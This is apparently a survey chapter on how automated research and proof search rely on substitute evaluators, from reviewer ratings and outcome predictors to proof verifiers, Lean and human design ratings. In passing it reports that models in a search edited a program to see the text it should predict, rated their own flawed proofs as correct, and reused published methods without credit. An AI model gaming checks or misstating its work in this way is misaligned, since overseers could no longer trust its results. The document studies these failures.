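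The AI proposals often called for large human evaluations that the researchers could not afford. The researchers replaced planned human ratings with automatic ones in six AI projects and in none of the human ones. One proposal called for native speakers to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. In the finished project, a language model rated the answers instead, which another reviewer counted as a weakness. Leaving out all six projects did not change the main result.

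The reviewers' comments suggest a more general cause, which is that many of them assumed the method would work. One found an AI idea exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Scores given on that assumption reflect the importance of success far more than its likelihood, so they favour proposals that promise a lot.

Other comparisons of untested text with tested work give similar results. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) paired each of 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to the literature did not prevent this. In Mishra, Sahu and colleagues' *AInstein* (2025), 20 experts compared solutions proposed by language models with those in ICLR 2026 submissions. When they had a preference, they thought the model's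 solution was more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons. Nobody tested the rewrites or the models' solutions, so some may have been better, but given the Stanford result, these preferences are weak evidence that they were.

All the AI ideas in the Stanford studies came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concerned prompting. The drop may be quite different with late-2026 models or in other fields. The reviewers' trouble predicting results is less likely to depend on the model, since they predicted no better for the human ideas.

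### Predicting which method will win

The makers of the second version of the AI Scientist chose three of 256 candidate papers by hand because language-model judges were too unreliable, and a conference workshop accepted one of the three. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* to explain why they trained a model to predict results. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had done better on most benchmarks. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, GPT-4.1 chose correctly for about 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% without training.

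Wen and colleagues presented each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing in each order would score 25% on average, so an untrained model that scores 52% could have some knowledge that position bias hides, or it could be guessing but choosing the same idea in both orders.

In a separate comparison on 45 NLP pairs, the trained system got 29 right. A majority vote of five experts got 22, which is no better than chance. The system also got 21 right out of 33 pairs from the projects that people carried out for Si and colleagues, where each pair was a new idea and its baseline. That is 63.6%, with a 95% range of roughly 47% to 78%, so the result is promising but could still be luck.

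Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on superficial features, using 289 features that another model had suggested. Its accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where such a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it pointed to the loser. The system had the most trouble with complex or specialised methods that did not work. A search that used it to score proposals could therefore get higher scores by making the proposals more complicated.

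Much smaller models can also learn the task, but they do worse on pairs from fields outside their training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs from NLP leaderboards. It scored 77.1% on new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Here too, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both presentation orders, so these scores are above chance. Mule and colleagues have not yet tested whether their models help choose among newly generated ideas.

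In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict the size of an idea's effect, which picking the better of two ideas does not measure. Models proposed 288 changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning competitions, and the researchers trained each changed version to measure its score. Five current models predicted that score from the task, the existing code and the proposed change. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the idea would improve or worsen the score in 82% of cases, and the R² between its predicted changes and the actual ones was 0.49.

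The square root of R² is the correlation, 0.70. By the same rule that applies to judges of charts, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average bring about 70% of the gain of the best one. For the open-weight model Kimi K3, the figure would be 36%. Both figures would probably be lower in an actual search, where all the changes aim to improve the score. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make it worse, which made good and bad changes easier to tell apart. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

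All five models underestimated large effects, which matters in a search for rare, large improvements. But Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, whereas many language models favour their own answers when judging written work. Models may rely less on taste when they are asked to predict a number that an experiment will test.

Forecasts can also be used after an experiment has started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models chose which of several training runs to continue based on the first 20% of each. On two sets of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices ended close to the best result and used 33.5% and 42.6% less compute than the usual method of continuing whichever runs are ahead. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs, the forecasts did not improve on that method.

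### Using the experiment as the score

If experiments take little enough compute, a search can run every idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas in ordinary language, and a model turns each one into changes to a working program. A computer cluster runs the changed program, and the result becomes the idea's score. Each new round contains variants of ideas that beat the baseline and ideas meant to be unlike anything tried before. A ten-round run tests 500 or 800 ideas.

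The experiments covered two problems. One was to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems within a fixed time. The search raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The other was to train a small model to a given level of accuracy as quickly as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The search also did better than proposing the same number of ideas independently and keeping the best. Of the three models used in the search, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better solutions over the rounds, while the other two stopped improving early.

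Running an idea replaces a reader's opinion with a measurement, so sounding exciting no longer helps a proposal. The measurement is exact only for how well this program does on this small model and dataset. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning methods also help larger models or work on other data. The 69.4% is also the best of about 500 results, so the winner's curse probably inflates it somewhat. Several times during development, models changed the program in a way that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this.

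Even with a reliable score, not every kind of optimization worked. When Si and colleagues used the results to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, so the training was of little use for finding one excellent idea. The model had learned to propose ideas that were easy to implement. On the second problem, two simple ideas accounted for 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end.

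### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the research judgment of current models. It tests them on eight machine-learning problems. The model chooses an experiment, reads the report and chooses the next one, while the same separate coding agent always does the programming. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem serves as the standard.

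The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert attempt needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human one. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have taken more than 14 months to double.

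TasteVal tests a different skill from rating a proposal, because a model gets results within hours and can replace a bad idea. It also gets a reliable score, measured on the same kind of data as the final test. To measure how much the score helps, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who still had their scores. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant, but it is about what one would expect if much of the model's efficiency depended on feedback. Without a score, the models built their own tests. The older Opus 4.5 built them mostly from its own training data, and they often predicted the final result poorly.

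The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results vary when nothing changes, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, which exposes it to the winner's curse. TasteVal supplies the problem, so it does not measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

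### Whether an idea is new

An experiment can show that a method works, but not that it is new. A reviewer can prove that an idea is not new by finding an earlier paper with the same method, but a search that finds nothing is inconclusive because the reviewer may have looked in the wrong place.

Judgments of originality depend heavily on how hard reviewers look for copying. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) had 13 experts look for it in 50 research documents written by AI. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a version of the Stanford agent with fewer seed ideas, and the rest were examples that the developers of the agent and of the AI Scientist had published. The experts found that 24% of the documents either matched the method of earlier work step by step or took a large part of their method from two or three papers, without giving credit. The researchers who wrote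 the earlier papers confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% when cases in which those researchers could not be reached are included.

Two of the four published examples from the Stanford agent were among the confirmed cases. In the agent's final step, a language model searches for similar papers and discards proposals that resemble them too closely, but this removes only about 1% of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise the methods of known papers as new proposals, and found automatic detectors inadequate for catching them. Their 50 documents included no human proposals, and experts who expect copying may find more of it anywhere, so the result does not show that models reuse earlier work more often than people do. It still shows that the novelty scores in the first Stanford study may be too generous, because the reviewers were not told to suspect copying.

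Automated reviewers are a poor remedy. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) cites earlier work in which reviews by language models focused on technical correctness and addressed novelty less than expert reviews did. A search scored by such a reviewer would face little penalty for repeating published work.

Comparing an idea with one paper doesn't show whether the idea is new. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, models reached the published solution less than 19% of the time. The other solutions may be new, or they may match papers that nobody compared them with. Si and colleagues found that several ideas from their execution-based search closely resembled papers from the previous three months. The model had not been given those papers, so it may have reached the ideas independently, but they were no longer new.

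Even among ideas that work, few seem to contain anything new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with access to the literature examine 540 solutions that 18 models had submitted in TasteVal. It found no new components in them, and the human experts' solutions had none either. Most of the better solutions combined known methods.

A set of ideas can also be unoriginal even when each one looks new by itself. Chen and colleagues took 11,683 published papers, mostly from recent years, and identified the few earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers to nine language models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas tried to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of the human papers. Merging or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas, compared with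 5.1% of the human papers.

Part of this difference may come from the task. Anyone given a handful of papers and asked for an idea is likely to combine them, whereas the human authors could draw on months of failed experiments and other reading. But the preference appeared in all nine models, and it matters for search because a judge that scores proposals one at a time has no basis for penalizing repetition. The population can fill up with proposals to unify two methods while every score stays high.

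## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical language

Testing a research idea takes an experiment, but a proof is right or wrong as soon as someone has written it down. No program can settle whether a proof in English is right, because such a proof leaves out most of its steps. For example, an author may write "by symmetry, we may assume that a is at most b" and rely on the reader to see why the other case is the same. The reader has to interpret the sentence, supply the missing argument and decide whether it holds, and no fixed set of rules covers that work. A language model can attempt it, but its verdict is a prediction and may be wrong in the same way every time.

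People who grade prose proofs are also substitute evaluators, because they get some verdicts wrong. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, cite an estimate that human graders correctly labelled 90.4% of the proofs in one large collection.

### A verifier, and a second model to check its reports

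DeepSeekMath-V2 searches over prose proofs and uses a trained language model, the verifier, to score them. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the errors it finds and gives a grade. A grade of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it is sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 means it has a fatal error or gap.

To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write and revise proofs, and asked mathematical experts to grade a random sample. The verifier then practised on the graded proofs. If the expert's grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned a reward of

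1 − |s′ − s|,

or nothing if its report lacked the required format.

A verifier can get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving it the right low grade and reporting an error that doesn't exist. The search uses the verifier's reports to revise proofs, so invented errors would lead it to rewrite correct steps. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the reports, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The reports' average quality, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. This rise shows that the verifier learned to write reports that the meta-verifier scores highly, which may not be quite the same as reports that experts would score highly.

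Shao and colleagues next trained the model to write proofs, using the verifier's grade as the reward. When they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof's grade and 24% on the model's assessment of its own proof, so that the model received a higher reward for identifying an error in its proof than for rating the flawed proof as correct.

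As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on each reported error. A proof received a low grade if enough reports survived the vote, and a grade of 1 if no check found a genuine error. This procedure replaced the experts entirely in the last two rounds of training. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the verifier cannot detect some type of flaw, proofs with that flaw get a 1, and the next verifier is trained to treat them as correct.

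### The search and the experts' marks

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 runs a search much like the cycle in AlphaEvolve:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the same statement.
2. It checks each proof 64 times, and the average grade becomes the proof's proxy score.
3. It takes the 64 proofs with the highest scores and pairs each with eight of its reports, preferring reports that found an error.
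4. It writes a revised proof for each pair and adds the results to the pool.
5. It repeats the cycle for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passes all 64 checks.

Each round can add 512 proofs, so a full run can produce more than 8,000. If each gets 64 checks, a run produces about half a million verdicts on one problem. The selection pressure is far higher than in MADE, whose searches compared at most 16 candidates.

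Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, the proofs earned 118 of 120 points, and the best human score that year was 90. Eleven of the twelve solutions were complete, and the other had minor errors. The search also solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four problems and part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad.

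People gave these marks, while the search selected proofs using the verifier's grades, so the marks are an outside assessment. The two sets of grades agreed well. Proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own work. However, the evidence covers only 24 problems from three contests, all of them public before the paper appeared. Shao and colleagues report no expert grades for the same model without the search, so the marks show that the final proofs were good but not how much the search improved them.

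In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on previously unpublished problems. They entered the 2026 IMO with three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, which wrote 384 first attempts per problem. Each proof received 16 verdicts, and the system accepted it only if all 16 gave full marks. Official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Four solutions earned full credit, and Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each.

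The system's own verifiers had estimated a total of about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that graded the proofs after the contest gave nearly the same figure. The whole excess over the graders' total came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models awarded about four points and the graders two. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. The error is small relative to the total, but it doubles the score on the two problems that the search had failed to solve.

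Further search helped on Problem 6 but not on Problem 3. Moshkov and colleagues let the system keep running after the contest, and after about eight and a half hours it found a new proof of Problem 6 with a higher internal score. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points out of seven.

### What 64 checks can and cannot catch

A flaw that the verifier misses 90% of the time has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 64 independent checks, but a search produces thousands of proofs. Suppose the problem is too hard for the model, and all of its 8,000 proofs contain a flaw of this kind. About nine of them would pass all 64 checks by chance, and the search would stop at the first. Running 64 new checks on that proof would expose the flaw 99.9% of the time.

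Fresh checks cannot catch a flaw that the verifier is unable to recognise. Suppose 5% of flawed proofs have such a flaw, and each check misses the flaw in any other flawed proof 90% of the time. If a proof must pass every check, adding checks also causes more correct proofs to be rejected. The last column of the table assumes that each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time.

| Checks, all of which a proof must pass | Flawed proofs that pass, if the verifier can see every flaw | Flawed proofs that pass, if it cannot see 5% of flaws | Correct proofs that pass |
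|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% | 99% |
| 16 | 18.5% | 22.6% | 85% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 53% |
| 256 | almost 0% | 5.0% | 8% |

Beyond 64 checks, the verifier in this example catches almost no additional wrong proofs and rejects most of the correct ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in practice in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They had a model judge each solution up to 64 times and rejected solutions with too many votes against them. More votes caught more wrong solutions at first, but the gain levelled off no matter how strictly they limited the rejection of correct ones.

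In their alternative, OSVerify, a proposer splits the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in each one, with the whole proof in view. A validator then takes one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The design relies on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. The table gives the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones.

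| Method, with the model gpt-oss-120b | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues used a weak model to imitate problems that are too hard for a stronger one. They also set the rejection thresholds using solutions they already knew to be correct or incorrect, which a searcher cannot do on an open problem. Even with that advantage, the best version accepted more than a third of the wrong solutions to research problems.

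*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes checks on an AI-assisted proof by Liu and two colleagues of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested repairs. This suggests that a different checking method can find errors that many repeated checks miss, although it is a single example and Liu helped to develop OSVerify.

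### When most accepted answers are wrong

A verifier with fairly good accuracy can still accept more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model attempts 700 open problems and 70 of its answers are correct. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 22% of the wrong ones:

| | Answers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 63 |
| Wrong | 630 | 139 |
| Total | 700 | 202 |

The verifier classifies 79% of the answers correctly, but 69% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only seven of the 700 answers were correct, 96% of the answers accepted by the same verifier would be wrong.

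Nie and colleagues turn this into a formula for the work left to experts. If p is the share of answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects and f the share of correct answers it loses, experts must read an average of

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

accepted answers for each correct one. In the example, that is 3.2. With the rejection rates for First Proof problems, and one answer in ten correct, it would be about 7.1 for voting and 4.6 for OSVerify with its trained validator.

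Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which writes and verifies proofs in ordinary language, produced numbers much like those in the table. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 run of Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open in an online database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia's verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. The team graded only answers that had passed, so the number of correct answers the verifier rejected is unknown.

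Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 were valid proofs of a different statement, often a trivial one. Some of these mismatches arose because many technical terms have more than one accepted definition, and Aletheia was not given the ones the database used. In other cases the database had copied the problem incorrectly. In at least one case, problem 75, the error was in Erdős's own wording, which the database had copied correctly.

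Misreading a problem is different from leaving a gap in a proof. A verifier that misreads the problem in the same way as the prover will correctly find every step valid, even though the proof answers the wrong question. The proxy score then accurately measures the wrong property. A sweep across hundreds of problems is especially prone to this error because a misread problem is often easier than the intended one, so easy misreadings make up a larger share of the successes than of the attempts.

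Of the 13 meaningful answers, five contained apparently new results. Two of these solved a whole problem, and three solved one part of a problem. For five other answers, Aletheia found existing solutions in the literature. The remaining three were rediscoveries of results that people later found there. The team had earlier counted nine new results, but the number fell as they searched the literature further. Feng and colleagues found this search and checking the intended meaning harder than checking the proofs. These figures come from the first version of their paper, dated January 2026. In a November account, Liu credits the study with four autonomous solutions instead of five.

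### How good the graders are

Three studies tested models as graders of competition proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to cost a set number of points. Two human graders scored the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades as closely as the two graders agreed with each other.

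Ospanov and colleagues improved grading without retraining the models. For each possible grade, a model argued that the solution deserved it. The same model then rated the arguments and returned most often to the grades that looked best supported or that it had tested least. The method scored 26.4% higher than the best earlier method on a standard measure of agreement with the human grades.

Training also helps models check proofs. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%. For the 20,904 training examples, three language models gave five verdicts on each proof, and the researchers kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People checked samples from each group of proofs and agreed with the models 94.3% of the time in the groups that the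 researchers accepted. Requiring agreement removes proofs that the models judge inconsistently, but it keeps any mistake that they all make, so the trained model can learn the same mistake.

It is less clear what a trained grader has learned. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains three dashes in a row. On a public test set, this rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes. A grader could learn either shortcut and score well on the test. If it learned the second, a search that used it would reward proofs for containing dashes.

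To look for such shortcuts, Mahdavi and colleagues trained a model to judge proofs and then tested it on problems with numerical answers. They chose equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each problem, so that style and topic would do little to reveal which were right. On ordinary proofs, training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%. On the balanced set, the share rose only from 60% to 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to notice poor style, such as missing justifications, and to be stricter. A stricter prompt, without any training, reached 58% on ordinary proofs.

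Many of the models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so current verifiers probably catch more errors, but they still miss some in research papers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts written by an internal model. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 of these preprints, all on central problems, and found a mistake in each that OpenAI's own models had missed. According to Liu, experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

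### First Proof and its referees

The tests above use fixed collections of proofs. In a project called First Proof, people grade what systems produce on new research problems. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) opened it in February with *First Proof*, which poses ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. Anyone could attempt them, and mathematicians discussed the results informally. Liu reports that OpenAI's internal model solved about five and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes a higher estimate, that all the models together solved about eight problems and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organizers found some of the solutions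 nearly impossible to check.

For the second round, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on 39 anonymous solutions from four systems. Two or three referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. On one problem, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

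The referees repeatedly found that the solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but gave little detail on the hardest step, sometimes remarking that it followed from "standard arguments". Some cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. Such a proof looks careful on most pages, so a verifier that averages its impression over the whole text would tend to rate it too highly. The reports show that a checker should focus on the steps that a proof explains least, but they do not show whether the systems' own checks encouraged this pattern.

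The reports also make a better test for verifiers, because they record where each error is and what is wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned them into a benchmark in which the errors a verifier reports must match those the referees found, so a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a bad proof for an invented reason.

In the third round, held in October, systems lost points for wrong answers, to encourage them to submit nothing when they had no proof. First Proof (2026) reports in its press release that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, and that ProofCouncil, a program that combines several models, solved nine. Both figures are two higher than in June, when ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model at the time attempted a different set of problems. Every submission from a system built on the open model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

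| Round in 2026 | OpenAI's model alone | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| June | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| October | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With ten problems per round, a gain of two could be partly luck. But the October problems allowed longer solutions, up to 12 pages instead of 8, so they were probably no easier. ProofCouncil's lead over the single model is the same in both rounds. In October, ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and the single model cost $36. Some of the lead may come from the other models ProofCouncil uses, and some from the extra computing.

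Correctness has improved faster than the other qualities that referees grade. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

### Translating a proof into Lean

Translating a proof into a formal language removes the need to trust a reader to check it. In Lean, the author writes the theorem as a formal expression, in which every term has one fixed definition, and then supplies a proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps, declared axioms or theorems it has already checked. It checks every step, however tedious, and gives the same result every time. The kernel therefore determines exactly whether a given text proves a given formal statement.

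*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, an evolutionary system whose candidates are unfinished Lean proofs. Language models rate these proofs to decide which ones to develop. The system settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope because there was no useful score for a partial proof. Here the language models' ratings provide that score, and the Lean kernel checks the finished proofs, so a wrong rating can waste computing time but cannot cause the search to accept an invalid proof.

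Turning an existing paper into Lean is harder than it sounds, because the prose omits steps and may contain errors. LeanMarathon, Zhang and colleagues' own system, divides the work among four agents:

1. The first reads the paper and writes a skeleton of formal statements, with a placeholder where each proof should go.
2. The second compares each main statement in the skeleton with the theorem that the researchers have specified, and reports any difference in assumptions, definitions or conclusion.
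3. Many copies of the third agent then prove the individual statements in parallel.
4. The fourth repairs statements that turn out to be wrong or impossible to prove.

The system proved all seven main theorems, and 258 statements in total, from two papers covering four Erdős problems. Aletheia had already solved one of these problems, number 1051, in prose. The second agent has to work before the proving starts, because a mistake in a main statement would cause all the later work to produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

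The leading example of a formal proof is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Liu recounts that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which was found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a short explanatory note but no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No team of referees could have read an argument of that length in a day, or perhaps ever, but Lean's kernel could establish that it was correct without anyone following it.

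Hard problems remain hard even with an exact evaluator. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem to settle each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%.

### What a certificate leaves to people

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. In Lean, for instance, subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 for 3 − 5, so an author who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one intended. An author can also add contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, stress that a checked proof establishes neither that its formal statement expresses the intended problem nor that the result is new.

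For the Riemann hypothesis, the first of these was easy to settle. The statement takes a few lines, and Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, already contained it, along with definitions that many people had used. Other results are harder to check. In September 2026 OpenAI released a formal proof, about 230,000 lines long, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Liu reports that critics disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October manuscripts. Four days after the manuscripts' release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

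Suppose someone had translated all 200 graded answers in the Aletheia study into Lean, keeping Aletheia's reading of each problem. Lean's kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed proofs and accepted the other 63. The share of accepted answers that addressed the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to 21%, and the rest would have been valid proofs of statements other than the intended one. Checking that a statement matches the intended question is far less work than checking a proof, but someone who knows the subject has to do it for every problem. If a language model does it, as in LeanMarathon, the search again depends on a substitute evaluator, though for a much smaller task.

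Checking a proof, even in Lean, does not establish whether its result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found published solutions that he did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One of the problems that Aletheia answered, number 1089, already had an answer in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have realised that they had settled a question of Erdős's.

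## Design quality and human scoring

Unlike the correctness of a proof, the look of an interface, the appeal of an image and the quality of a story are matters of human judgment, so the obvious evaluator is a person. A person's rating is still a proxy score, because the design is usually meant for other people too.

### Breeding designs by eye

In interactive evolutionary computation, a program shows a person a set of candidates, the person picks or rates them, and the program combines and alters the favourites to make the next generation. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers on the method. The method goes back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who used it in 1986 to breed insect-like line drawings, and researchers later applied it to jazz melodies, industrial design and the tuning of hearing aids. In SBART, a program for making abstract pictures,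 the user picks favourites from 20 images and gets 20 new ones bred from them. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, a common type of image generator, by blending the random noise that the chosen images were generated from.

People's ratings fluctuate, but in simulations that Takagi cites, this had little effect on the search. Fatigue is a more serious problem, because users will usually rate 10 or 20 generations at most. Each generation is also limited to the number of images that fit on a screen, or the number of sounds a listener can remember.

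The benefit also depends on the user. In one experiment that Takagi describes, people lit a computer-generated scene either by hand or by breeding lighting arrangements. Breeding helped people with little or no experience, but it gave experienced designers no significant advantage because they already knew what they wanted. Takagi (2002), in the Japanese edition of *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, also describes an operator who evolved a filter to repair distorted speech, judging the results by ear. Other listeners confirmed that the speech sounded better.

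Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, reduced fatigue by dividing the work among users. A user could start from random images or continue from a picture that someone else had published. Secretan, Beato and colleagues report in *Picbreeder* (2011) that users published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations of selection. That is about 20 generations per image, close to Takagi's limit for one person, but a picture that ten users had worked on in turn could have 200 generations behind it. The users who published the pictures had usually also selected the parent images, so the number of published images is not an independent assessment of their quality. Secretan and colleagues judged that the method could not yet match expert artists, and most of the site's visitors showed little interest in evolving anything.

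### What human ratings cost

A person who rates 20 candidates in each of 50 generations gives 1,000 ratings. At 15 seconds each, that takes four hours and ten minutes without breaks. A search through 5,000 candidates would take 21 hours, and a search through a million, as in FunSearch, more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Fifteen seconds is realistic, if slightly fast. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), 20 people compared the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens. Each person took between two and a half and four hours, or 15 to 24 seconds per pair.

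Professional designers cost more. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had ten of them compare posters, logos and other graphics from four image generators. They worked about 145 hours in total at roughly $90 an hour, for a total of about $13,000, and made 21,600 judgments, five on each of 4,320 pairs. A program search would typically need more comparisons than this, though even this many would be a lot for a design budget to cover.

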